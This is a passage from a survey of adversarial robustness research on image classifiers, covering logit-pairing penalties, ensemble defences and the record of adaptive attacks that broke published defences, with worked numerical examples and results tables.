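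However, a network can lower the revised penalty in a different way without becoming more robust. Adding 100 to every logit turns the two lists into (104, 100, 100) and (100, 104, 100), which point in almost the same direction. The squared distance falls from 2 to about 0.001, while every probability and every answer stays the same. A network could do this by raising all the biases of its last layer. Only experiments can show whether training finds this solution, but a low value of the revised penalty, like a low value of the original, does not prove robustness.

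Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with parameter interpolation. After each pass through the training images, they replaced the network's parameters with a weighted average of the new and previous ones. The weight on the previous parameters grew from about 18% after the first pass to 93% after 120. They tested the result with 20-step PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The penalty's contribution is clearest among Wide ResNets that all used interpolation.

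| Penalty, with interpolation | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 48.4% | 29.5% |
| ALP | 83.4% | 52.4% | 28.9% |
| TRADES | 82.1% | 53.7% | 29.3% |
| Revised pairing term | 85.0% | 53.8% | 30.1% |

The CIFAR-10 results are some of the best evidence that pairing can help. Even the original ALP term added four points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and the revised term matched the robustness of TRADES while keeping about three points more ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the original term lowered robust accuracy slightly, and the revised one raised it by only 0.6 points. Almost all of the improvement there came from averaging the parameters.

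Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, also compare the direction of the logits. They add a small module that can weaken or strengthen the network's internal signals, and they train the weakened version to give an image and its attacked copy logits that point the same way. The strengthened version produces a third set of logits, which the attacked copy's logits should not resemble. Adding a constant to every logit would make all three sets look alike, so this contrast removes the benefit of doing so.

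They tested with FGSM, PGD of 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. Adding the method to the adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD, 4.1 under Carlini–Wagner and 3.0 under AutoAttack. The gain under AutoAttack, the strongest attack, was about a third of the gain under 20-step PGD, and the module itself may account for part of that smaller gain.

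### A penalty against attacks not yet known

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, use a logit penalty for a different purpose. Their defender trains against one type of attack, puts the network into use and adjusts it whenever someone invents another type. Such adjustments tend to destroy robustness to the earlier attacks. The proposed penalty, adversarial L2 regularisation, is the largest distance that an attack can move the logits:

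mean over images of max over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

Like TRADES, it uses an attack that maximises the penalty, and like ALP, it compares logits.

Dai and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem. The difference between a network's average losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances each attack can move the logits, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The theorem assumes the loss can change only at a limited rate as the logits move. Cross-entropy meets this condition, but a count of mistakes does not, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. In the three-class example, the attack raises the cross-entropy by 4.0, and shrinking the logits tenfold cuts this to 0.4 while the attack still succeeds. The theorem therefore does not ensure that a smaller penalty means fewer mistakes, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

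In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks, which limit the overall size of a change instead of the change to each pixel value. They then tested the networks against three other types of attack: the usual pixel-wise attack at a budget of 8; StAdv, which distorts the picture's geometry; and ReColor, which shifts its colours.

| Attack | Adversarial training | With the penalty |
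|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| L2, used in training | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| Pixel-wise | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| StAdv | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| ReColor | 44.9% | 65.5% |
| Worst of the four on each image | 1.2% | 31.3% |

Some rows were tested more thoroughly than others. Dai and colleagues used the full AutoAttack for the L2 and pixel-wise attacks, where the penalty added 0.1 and 5.6 points. The much larger gains were under StAdv and ReColor, which they ran for only 20 steps. A released ALP model had also appeared robust at its default setting of 20 steps. The StAdv result may be real, but it needs to be tested with a longer attack and restarts before anyone can rely on it.

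The penalty also helped during later adjustments. After the network had been adjusted to all four attack types in turn, its accuracy under the worst of them was 34.9% with the penalty and 29.4% without. Training from scratch against the worst of the four attacks reached 37.4% but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence of adjustments. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better than step-by-step adjustment.

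### Claims without adversarial training

Logit squeezing was first attractive because it offered hope of robustness without the computation needed to generate attacks. Zhang, Lou and colleagues pursue the same goal in a 2026 preprint, *Neural Uncertainty Principle*. They start from an ordinary trained network and train it further on partly masked images. When the network is wrong or unsure about an image, they find the pixels with the largest product of value and gradient and replace them with random values. A second version adds a penalty on the variance of the logits, which resembles squeezing but does not change when a constant is added to all of them. It also adds a term that compares the predictions for the masked image with those for a plain image of the same average brightness.

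They tested networks for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, using 20-step PGD and Auto-PGD with two different losses.

| Network and training | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 44.1% | 43.9% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-18, masking | 77.6% | 77.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-18, masking and penalties | 62.7% | 36.9% | 43.3% |
| ViT-Tiny, TRADES | 33.0% | 32.5% | 35.5% |
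| ViT-Tiny, masking and penalties | 43.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 30.7% | 30.5% | 28.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0, masking and penalties | 48.5% | 21.9% | 28.4% |

With masking alone, changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR reduced the ResNet's accuracy from 77.0% to 1.3%. Both attacks targeted the same network with the same permitted changes, so the cross-entropy attack had missed adversarial examples that existed. Zhang, Lou and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that masking affects only one "channel" of vulnerability. Gradient masking is a simpler explanation. They say their networks contain no gradient-obfuscating mechanism at test time, but training can mask gradients without such a mechanism, as it did in the networks trained on one-step attacks.

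Adding the penalties made the results more even, and Zhang, Lou and colleagues emphasise that the ResNet scored 43.3% under DLR, close to TRADES, with about a third of the training time. But an attacker can choose the loss, so the ResNet's robust accuracy is at most 36.9%, compared with at most 42.3% for TRADES. Combining the attacks image by image could lower both figures. The upper limits are 14.6% and 32.5% on ViT-Tiny, and 21.9% and 28.1% on EfficientNet-B0.

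The ResNet's accuracy also falls from 62.7% under PGD to 36.9% under Auto-PGD with the same cross-entropy loss, which suggests that its loss surface is hard to search. The scores for TRADES barely change between these attacks. Zhang, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the full AutoAttack, and all three of their attacks need gradients. They present the experiments as tests of a theory rather than as a finished defence. Until someone attacks the networks with Square Attack or many restarts, 36.9% is only an upper bound on the ResNet's robust accuracy.

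## Ensembles that combine several models' predictions

Despite its name, ensemble adversarial training produces a single classifier, because the other models only supply training examples. A different family of defences keeps several models, the members, and combines their predictions on every image. If fₘ(x) is the list of logits from member m, an ensemble of M members computes

(1/M) Σₘ g(fₘ(x))

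and answers with the highest-scoring class. In logit averaging, g leaves the logits unchanged. In probability averaging, g is the softmax function. In majority voting, g gives 1 to the member's top class and 0 to every other class.

Averaging several models' predictions usually improves accuracy on unmodified inputs, while adversarial training usually lowers it. An ensemble that also withstood attacks would therefore provide robustness with less loss of accuracy.

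### Different mistakes and shared ones

Combining several models' predictions is meant to protect against adversarial examples. This assumes that the models make different mistakes, so a change that fools one leaves most of the others unaffected. It also assumes that an attacker cannot find one change that fools enough of them together.

Combining models can reduce ordinary mistakes. If three classifiers each misclassify 20% of images and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. But adversarial examples transfer between models, so the models' errors under attack are far from independent.

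*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested an ensemble whose members were each trained on images transformed in a different way. Among members trained on shifted, flipped or rotated images, PGD examples made on one member fooled another 59.7% of the time on average. If an attacker has fooled one of three members, and each of the other two is fooled independently with a probability of 60%, then at least one of them is fooled 84% of the time, which is enough to win the vote. In the experiments, attacking a single member cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average.

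Two other attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, did little harm when Liao and colleagues made the examples using one member. When the researchers combined the perturbations computed for all members, accuracy fell to about 70% and 20% respectively. Ensembles trained on irreversibly transformed images, such as compressed or noisy ones, did better, with about 50% accuracy under PGD. However, they were tested only on transferred examples, because an attacker cannot easily carry a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation to the original image. Adding more members made little difference.

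Lower transfer would not be enough either, because an attacker who knows the members can optimise against all of them. Suppose three members each start with the true class two logits ahead of its only rival, and each responds to a different pixel. Moving pixel 1 by the full budget lowers member A's lead by 4, moving pixel 2 lowers B's by 4, and moving pixel 3 lowers C's by 8.

| Pixels changed | Lead in A | Lead in B | Lead in C | Majority vote | Average logits |
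|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | Right | Right |
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 | Right | Right |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −6 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 and 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −2 | −2 | −6 | Wrong | Wrong |

The attacker fools all three members, even though they are as different as possible in that a change aimed at one doesn't affect the others. The budget limits each pixel separately, so changing one pixel leaves the full budget for the rest. With averaged logits, the attacker can also win by fooling only C, because C's large error outweighs the other two members' correct answers.

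Diversity helps more if the attacker faces a limit on the overall length of the change. In a majority vote of three linear models, the attacker must fool two. If a change of length r can fool any one model and the models' gradients are perpendicular, fooling two takes a change of length √2 · r, or about 1.4r. Diversity can at most double the required length to 2r, which happens when every pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of −0.5. The three similarities cannot all be lower, because the squared length of the sum of three unit vectors equals 3 plus twice the sum of their pairwise cosines, and a squared length cannot be negative.

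### Weak defences in combination

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They attacked three combinations:

- Feature squeezing compares a classifier's predictions for an image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. A large disagreement marks the image as adversarial.
- The "specialists+1" ensemble has one classifier for all ten MNIST digits and 20 specialists for subsets of them. Disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence.
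- The last combination joins three detectors from separate research groups and rejects an image if any of them flags it.

All the attacks were adaptive, meaning that He and colleagues designed them with knowledge of the defence. Against the specialists, for example, they searched for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

where t is the wrong class the attacker wants and J is a penalty that falls as member Fⱼ moves towards it. The sum includes the generalist and every specialist that can answer t. Extending an attack from one model to many takes little more than adding up their penalties.

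The table gives the average length of the successful changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Fewer colours only | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

The specialists made the attacker's changes 81% larger, and the three detectors made them about 60% larger. These are real gains, but He and colleagues judged the changes still small, and imperceptible on CIFAR-10. Fooling the full squeezing defence on CIFAR-10 apparently took a smaller change than fooling one of its parts, probably because the attack on that part had not found the smallest change that would work. A measured distance, like measured robust accuracy, is only an upper bound on the true value.

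He and colleagues suggest that the gains were small partly because adversarial examples transferred between detectors. Examples made to evade either of two detectors also evaded the third 92% to 96% of the time, so the third added almost nothing. Examples made to evade the third detector evaded each of the other two only 18% to 21% of the time. Transfer therefore explains only part of the failure, and the rest came from optimising examples against all the detectors jointly.

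Outside image classification, *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested 12 malware, intrusion and spam detectors with 15 attacks and also found that existing ensembles did not guarantee more robustness against adaptive attackers.

### Training members to differ

If ordinary members share too many weaknesses, training might push them apart. Three methods became the standard examples.

Tianyu Pang and others proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) in 2019. ADP lets the members agree on the correct class but trains them to rank the wrong classes differently. It treats each member's probabilities for the wrong classes as a vector and scales that vector to length 1. The vectors form the columns of a matrix V, and training increases the logarithm of det(VᵀV), which is larger when their directions differ more. For two members, the determinant is 1 − cos², where cos is the cosine similarity of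 their vectors. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) give 0.08, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the maximum of 1. A second term encourages a less confident average prediction.

ADP controls what the members predict for unaltered images, but an attack depends on how those predictions change when the image is altered. The same perturbation can lower two members' confidence in the right class even if they favour different wrong classes.

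Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi addressed the gradients directly in 2019. Their gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises members whose loss gradients point the same way:

log Σ over pairs a < b of exp( cos(∇ₓLₐ, ∇ₓL_b) )

This matches the geometric argument more closely, but it constrains the gradients only at the training images, and a many-step attack soon moves away from those points. Training can also lower the penalty by curving the members' loss surfaces close to each image, much as it does in networks trained on one-step attacks.

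DVERGE, which Huanrui Yang and others introduced in 2020, trains members on each other's weaknesses. It alters an image until one member's internal features for it resemble those for a different image, then trains the other members to give the altered image its original label. The method is similar to ensemble adversarial training, except that the source models keep training and all of them remain in the final ensemble.

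Florian Tramèr and others broke ADP in a 2020 study of thirteen defences. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, then tested a wider range of ensembles and found two reasons why standard attacks had made them look more robust than they were. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, very confident members give the attack almost no gradient, just as a single network with very large logits does. Diversity also weakens the attack, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when the attack adds them.

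The MORA attack weights each ensemble member's gradient by how easy that member is to attack, and updates the weights as the attack proceeds. Majority voting has no useful gradient, so MORA replaces each vote with a softmax of the logits divided by 0.1. This turns a lead of one logit into a lead of ten, so the softmax gives the leading class nearly a full vote but still changes smoothly.

MORA reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences to 0% or close to it, at a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 (about 5 on the 0–255 scale) and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, both below the usual budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. It could fool ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles even when most of their members still answered correctly, as in the third row of the worked example. At the smaller budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, an eight-member DVERGE ensemble kept an accuracy of roughly 40% or more, so mutual training made very small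 attacks harder.

### Choosing members at random

Some ensembles add randomness so that the attacker cannot know exactly which model will process the image. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) adds random noise to the layers of one network and combines its predictions over many runs. On CIFAR-10, combining 50 runs was about 8% more accurate than using one run under weak attacks, but less accurate under strong attacks.

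Voting explains both results. If each noisy run classifies an attacked image correctly with 60% probability, a majority vote over 51 runs is right about 93% of the time. If the attacker lowers that probability to 40%, the vote is right only 7% of the time, while a single run would still be right 40% of the time. Voting reduces the effect of chance, which helps the defender only while the attack is too weak to fool most runs.

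A randomised ensemble instead picks one member for each image. The attacker wants to lower the expected accuracy, which is the share of members that classify the image correctly. Suppose moving an image one unit to the left fools member A and moving it one unit to the right fools member B. The two gradients are equal and opposite, so PGD on the average loss does not move the image, and the measured accuracy stays at 100% even though a step in either direction would cut it to 50%.

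Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag showed in 2022 that standard adaptive PGD can overestimate the robustness of randomised ensembles. Their own attack goes through the ensemble's members one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the expected accuracy. Under this attack, randomised ensembles of adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. The ensembles had seemed more robust in earlier tests because PGD used the gradient averaged over their members.

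### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined several of these ideas in one network to try to build a classifier that sees pictures more as people do. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* (2024), a post about the work, presents the problem as a "baby version" of general AI alignment.

In this defence, the network receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across), scaled back to the same size and stacked. The defence alters each copy with random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour, to imitate the eye's constant small movements.

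The second part collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple linear classifier to each one. When an attack caused the last layer to classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on most earlier layers still predicted a dog. Attacks on early, middle and late layers mainly affected layers in the same part of the network, so the layers could serve as members of an ensemble.

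The third part, CrossMax, combines the members' predictions. It subtracts each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across members. It then gives each class its median score or, for layers of one network, its third-highest. The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one extravagant bid has limited influence.

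Suppose two members correctly classify an image of a cat, giving cat and dog the logits (5, 3), and an attacker has pushed a third member's logits to (0, 20). The average logits are 3.3 for cat and 8.7 for dog, so averaging predicts dog. CrossMax turns the three lists into (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), whose medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so it predicts cat. But each class's score comes from only one member, so its gradient excludes the others and changes abruptly when a different member supplies the median.

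In the same paper, ten ordinary networks combined by the mean or median fell to about 0% accuracy at a budget of 8. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that combining three networks, each with all three parts of the defence, gave about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Light adversarial training raised the figures to 78% and 51%. The best published results were 73.7% and 42.7%, so the defence seemed to match or beat adversarial training without needing it.

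The CIFAR-10 figures came from 128 images, so their sampling error is about seven points either way, which is more than the claimed lead. The CIFAR-100 figures came from 512 images. The same table lists 37.3% accuracy after both attacks for the network whose headline accuracy was 48%. The 48% appears to be the accuracy when the attacked images passed through the network again with fresh noise.

When Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised an image towards a class in these attacks, they also saw recognisable features of that class rather than noise. They proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model whose adversarial changes usually make sense to people will also be robust. This was persuasive because earlier robust networks had shown the same property, and because a masked gradient should not lead to a recognisable picture.

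### The re-evaluation and its own error

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code and found severe gradient masking. Plots of the loss around an image were full of spikes. Holding the random changes constant made the loss surface much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained.

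They also tested the original evaluation by replacing the network's last layer with one trained so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. A sufficiently strong attack should succeed on every image, but the original attack succeeded on only 60%.

Their own attack used known techniques. They made the adversarial examples on a copy of the network that averaged its layers' logits instead of using CrossMax, then transferred them to the real defence. To deal with the randomness, they averaged the gradient over K random versions tₖ(x) of the image, a method known as expectation over transformation:

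(1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(θ, tₖ(x), y)

Each row of the table from PGD onwards adds to the attack above it. The budget is 8.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random versions | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
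| Combined with a similar attack using Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Removing CrossMax from the attack made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. If CrossMax had provided robustness, adversarial examples made without it should have fooled the full defence less often than direct attacks did. The final CIFAR-10 accuracy is barely above the 10% that a model would score by always giving the same answer. On CIFAR-100, where the same strategy would score 1%, some robustness may remain. The test used 100 images, so the sampling error is six or seven points, far too little to explain the fall in accuracy.

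These are corrected figures. The first version of the re-evaluation, in November 2024, reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack exceeded the allowed change to the image, as Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each with the budget of 8 measured from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The change had reached about 31 after four rounds and could reach 160 after 20. The re-evaluators acknowledged the error and thanked Fort in the corrected version for finding it. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

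Fort's own attack stayed within the budget and left more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He tested a stronger network, with votes from all 54 layers, and called the result preliminary. The two sides therefore disagree about how much robustness remains, but even Fort's figure is consistent with a large drop from the original 48%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims, so nobody outside the original project could retest them.

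Fort also questions what counts as a successful attack. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the network classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the network. If a change alters what people see, the new answer is arguably not a mistake. However, two examples with a restricted choice cannot show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some, but not all, of their successful changes looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog. Their results also undermine the hypothesis that interpretable changes imply robustness. Robust networks often have interpretable gradients, but this network had interpretable gradients and little robustness.

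### Robust members and certified votes

Ensembles look more promising when each member is robust. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, acknowledge that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Gagné had helped design the specialists+1 ensemble that He and colleagues broke. In Philippon and Gagné's design, each member answers a yes-or-no question, and each class has its own code of correct answers. The ensemble chooses the class whose code differs from the members' answers in the fewest places. If every pair of codes differs in at least five places, the ensemble can still choose the right class when two members are wrong. Earlier versions of this design also failed under adaptive attack. Philippon and Gagné changed the architecture and report that the result was more robust than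 ordinary ensembles, and that adversarial training improved it further.

Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, build the members from one adversarially trained network by removing different sets of its parameters. They choose members with a diversity score:

1 − p₂ / p₁

Here p₁ is the probability that a randomly chosen member fails under attack, and p₂ is the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail. If p₁ is 30% and p₂ is 24%, the score is 0.2. They report the best robustness among methods for compressing adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with predictions up to 1.86 times faster. That comparison doesn't show whether the ensemble outperforms a single full-sized network. An attacker who optimises against two members together may also make both fail at a rate higher than p₂.

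Making each member of an ensemble more robust can also make adversarial examples transfer more easily between members. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found this trade-off when lowering networks' Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. The proposed remedy, LOTOS, trains corresponding layers of different members to respond most strongly to perpendicular directions. LOTOS resembles GAL, but it constrains the layers themselves instead of the gradients at particular images.

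Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee that does not depend on how well anyone attacks the ensemble. It takes a vote over many noisy copies of one image, often about a thousand, all classified by the same network. Jeremy Cohen and others proved in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and one class wins with probability p above one half, no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

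can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the guaranteed length is 0.58. Because a finite number of votes can only estimate p, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

The guarantee is also small compared with the attacks above. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a change of length 1.74, three times the guaranteed length of 0.58. The guarantee covers every pixel-wise attack only up to a budget of about 2.7/255, and it requires a thousand predictions per image.

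## Adaptive attacks, the record of broken defences and present tests

Adversarial logit pairing lost most of its measured robustness when attacked by ordinary PGD with more steps, larger steps and restarts. The defence *Ensemble everything everywhere* withstood long runs of PGD much better, and lost most of its measured robustness only after attackers removed the component that blocked the gradient when making their adversarial examples.

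The second approach is an adaptive attack, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the new version needs a new attack.

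### Longer attacks and adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences, and two of them show the difference well.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the ensemble defence adaptive diversity promoting by tuning PGD and adding a second attack, neither of which depends on how the ensemble works. The original evaluation used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget, and measured 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale). Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three repeats. For the remaining images, they used an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified picture and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Repeating this attack brought accuracy to 0%.

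The other defence, "The Odds are Odd", tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to the image. If y is the predicted class, i another class and z the logits, it computes

E[ ( zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ) − ( zᵢ(x) − z_y(x) ) ]

where δ is the noise. This is the amount by which noise shrinks the predicted class's lead over class i, and the defence rejects the image if the amount is too large. Suppose a genuine photograph has a lead of 6, which noise reduces to 5. The difference is 1, and the image passes. A PGD example might have an exaggerated lead of 30 that noise cuts to 12, a difference of 18. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just across the boundary, so its lead might be 0.1 and turn into a deficit of 4 under noise. The defence catches both.

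More PGD steps would not help here, because they push the lead even higher. The attacker needs an example whose lead is of ordinary size and survives noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore took a genuine image x_t from another class and searched for a permitted change that minimises

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The attack uses the same squared distance that logit pairing penalises. The defence's claimed detection rate of 71.4% fell to 17% under this attack, and to 0% once the attack also averaged over the noise.

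### Ten detectors

The first large re-test covered only detectors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested the ten methods described in the first seven papers that proposed detecting adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly.

One defence added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and retrained it. The retrained network caught 98.5% of adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, and the average length of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

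A similar method used a separate detector network, so the attacker had to fool two networks together. Carlini and Wagner joined them into one function with an extra class, whose score is

(d + 1) · (highest logit of the classifier)

where d is the detector's logit. If d is positive, meaning that the detector has flagged the image, the extra class wins. If d is negative, the classifier's usual answer wins. An ordinary attack on the combined function again succeeded every time, with an average length of 2.31.

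If an attack's loss varies by several orders of magnitude, no single weight can balance it against the size of the change to the input, and the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the defence. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

Five of the ten methods added no robustness against attacks designed for them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know they were in use.

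### Nine papers from one conference

Athalye and colleagues next examined defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They included all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. They left out two certified methods and ensemble adversarial training, which claimed only black-box robustness. Their count of broken defences is therefore not evidence for or against ensemble adversarial training.

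Seven of the nine defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defence's design rather than masking that a network learns, as in one-step adversarial training. The paper describes three causes and a different way for an attacker to overcome each.

| Obfuscated gradient | Cause | Attacker's remedy | Example | Accuracy before and after |
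|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no useful gradient, such as rounding | A smooth substitute when computing the gradient | Thermometer encoding | 50% → 0% |
| Stochastic | Random choices at test time | Averaging gradients over many random choices | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% → 0.0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very deep computation, such as a network applied repeatedly | A change of variable or a smooth substitute | PixelDefend | 46% → 9% |

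Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attackers ran the image forwards through the real encoding but, when working backwards, treated each digit as rising gradually with the pixel value. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Using the gradual version in both directions was many times less effective, because the attack then optimised against a different network from the one being defended.

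Random resizing and padding was the runner-up in the NIPS 2017 competition. Its designers had considered an attack that averages over many random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran that attack, and it worked even when they required the network to be wrong ten times out of ten.

They broke six of the seven completely. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. They could not reduce the claimed accuracy of two other defences. The multi-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, and *Cascade* kept about 15% with half that budget. The claim for *Cascade* survived partly because it was so modest, as its authors had already run a strong attack.

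### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

These results led more researchers to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did by 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the better tests had produced better defences, they re-tested thirteen published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. The table shows seven of them on CIFAR-10, all at a budget of 8 except the ensemble in the first row.

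| Defence | Accuracy in earlier tests | After the re-test | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive diversity promoting | 48% | 0% | Tuned steps, repeats and a second attack |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients averaged over nearby points |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | Under 0.5% | A loss suited to the network's outputs |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Removal of numerically unstable operations |
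| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Gradients computed through the whole defence |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Gradients averaged over the defence's randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | A separate attack towards each wrong class |

k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its k strongest signals and sets the others to zero, so a minute change to the image can switch a different set of signals on. The loss then consists of small plateaus with jumps between them, and the gradient describes only the plateau on which the image happens to sit. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the broader trend by averaging the gradient over M = 20,000 random points around the image:

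g(x) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(θ, x + δⱼ, y)

An attack that took a hundred steps along this average broke the defence almost completely. Adversarial training alone would have kept robust accuracy above 40% on the same type of network, so the defence had destroyed real robustness by training against a weak attack. Thermometer encoding had also made an adversarially trained network less robust, lowering its robust accuracy from nearly 50% to 30%.

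The defences in this table were broken to different degrees. Under attack, the accuracy of mixup inference, which blends the test image with other pictures, fell to roughly the 42.5% of the adversarially trained network underneath it. The blending had added almost nothing, but the network remained as robust as before. ME-Net hides random pixels and reconstructs them. Its classifier still kept about 10% accuracy under attack without this preprocessing or any adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues show that all thirteen robustness claims were too high and that in most cases the defended network ended up no better than an undefended one, but they do not claim that the ideas have no merit.

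The attacks used only techniques already in the literature and were simpler than the attacks the defenders had tried. The defenders acknowledged that the attack worked in every case but one, where nobody replied.

### Cases since 2024

SABRE, a defence that cleans images before classification, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found signs of gradient masking in SABRE's evaluation and traced them to a bug. Correcting one line of code cut SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's developers then added a new component, but Carlini changed one more line and brought accuracy below the baseline's. They revised the defence twice more. Carlini broke one revision by disabling a line during the attack and the other by adding a minus sign to one of the attack's settings.

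Gradient masking can also arise in undefended models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that read marks on voting papers. It reports that trained models often give one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1, so rounding reduces the gradient to zero and the attack stalls. On another model, Auto-PGD behaved erratically as the budget grew. A modified form of the logit-based DLR loss solved the problem.

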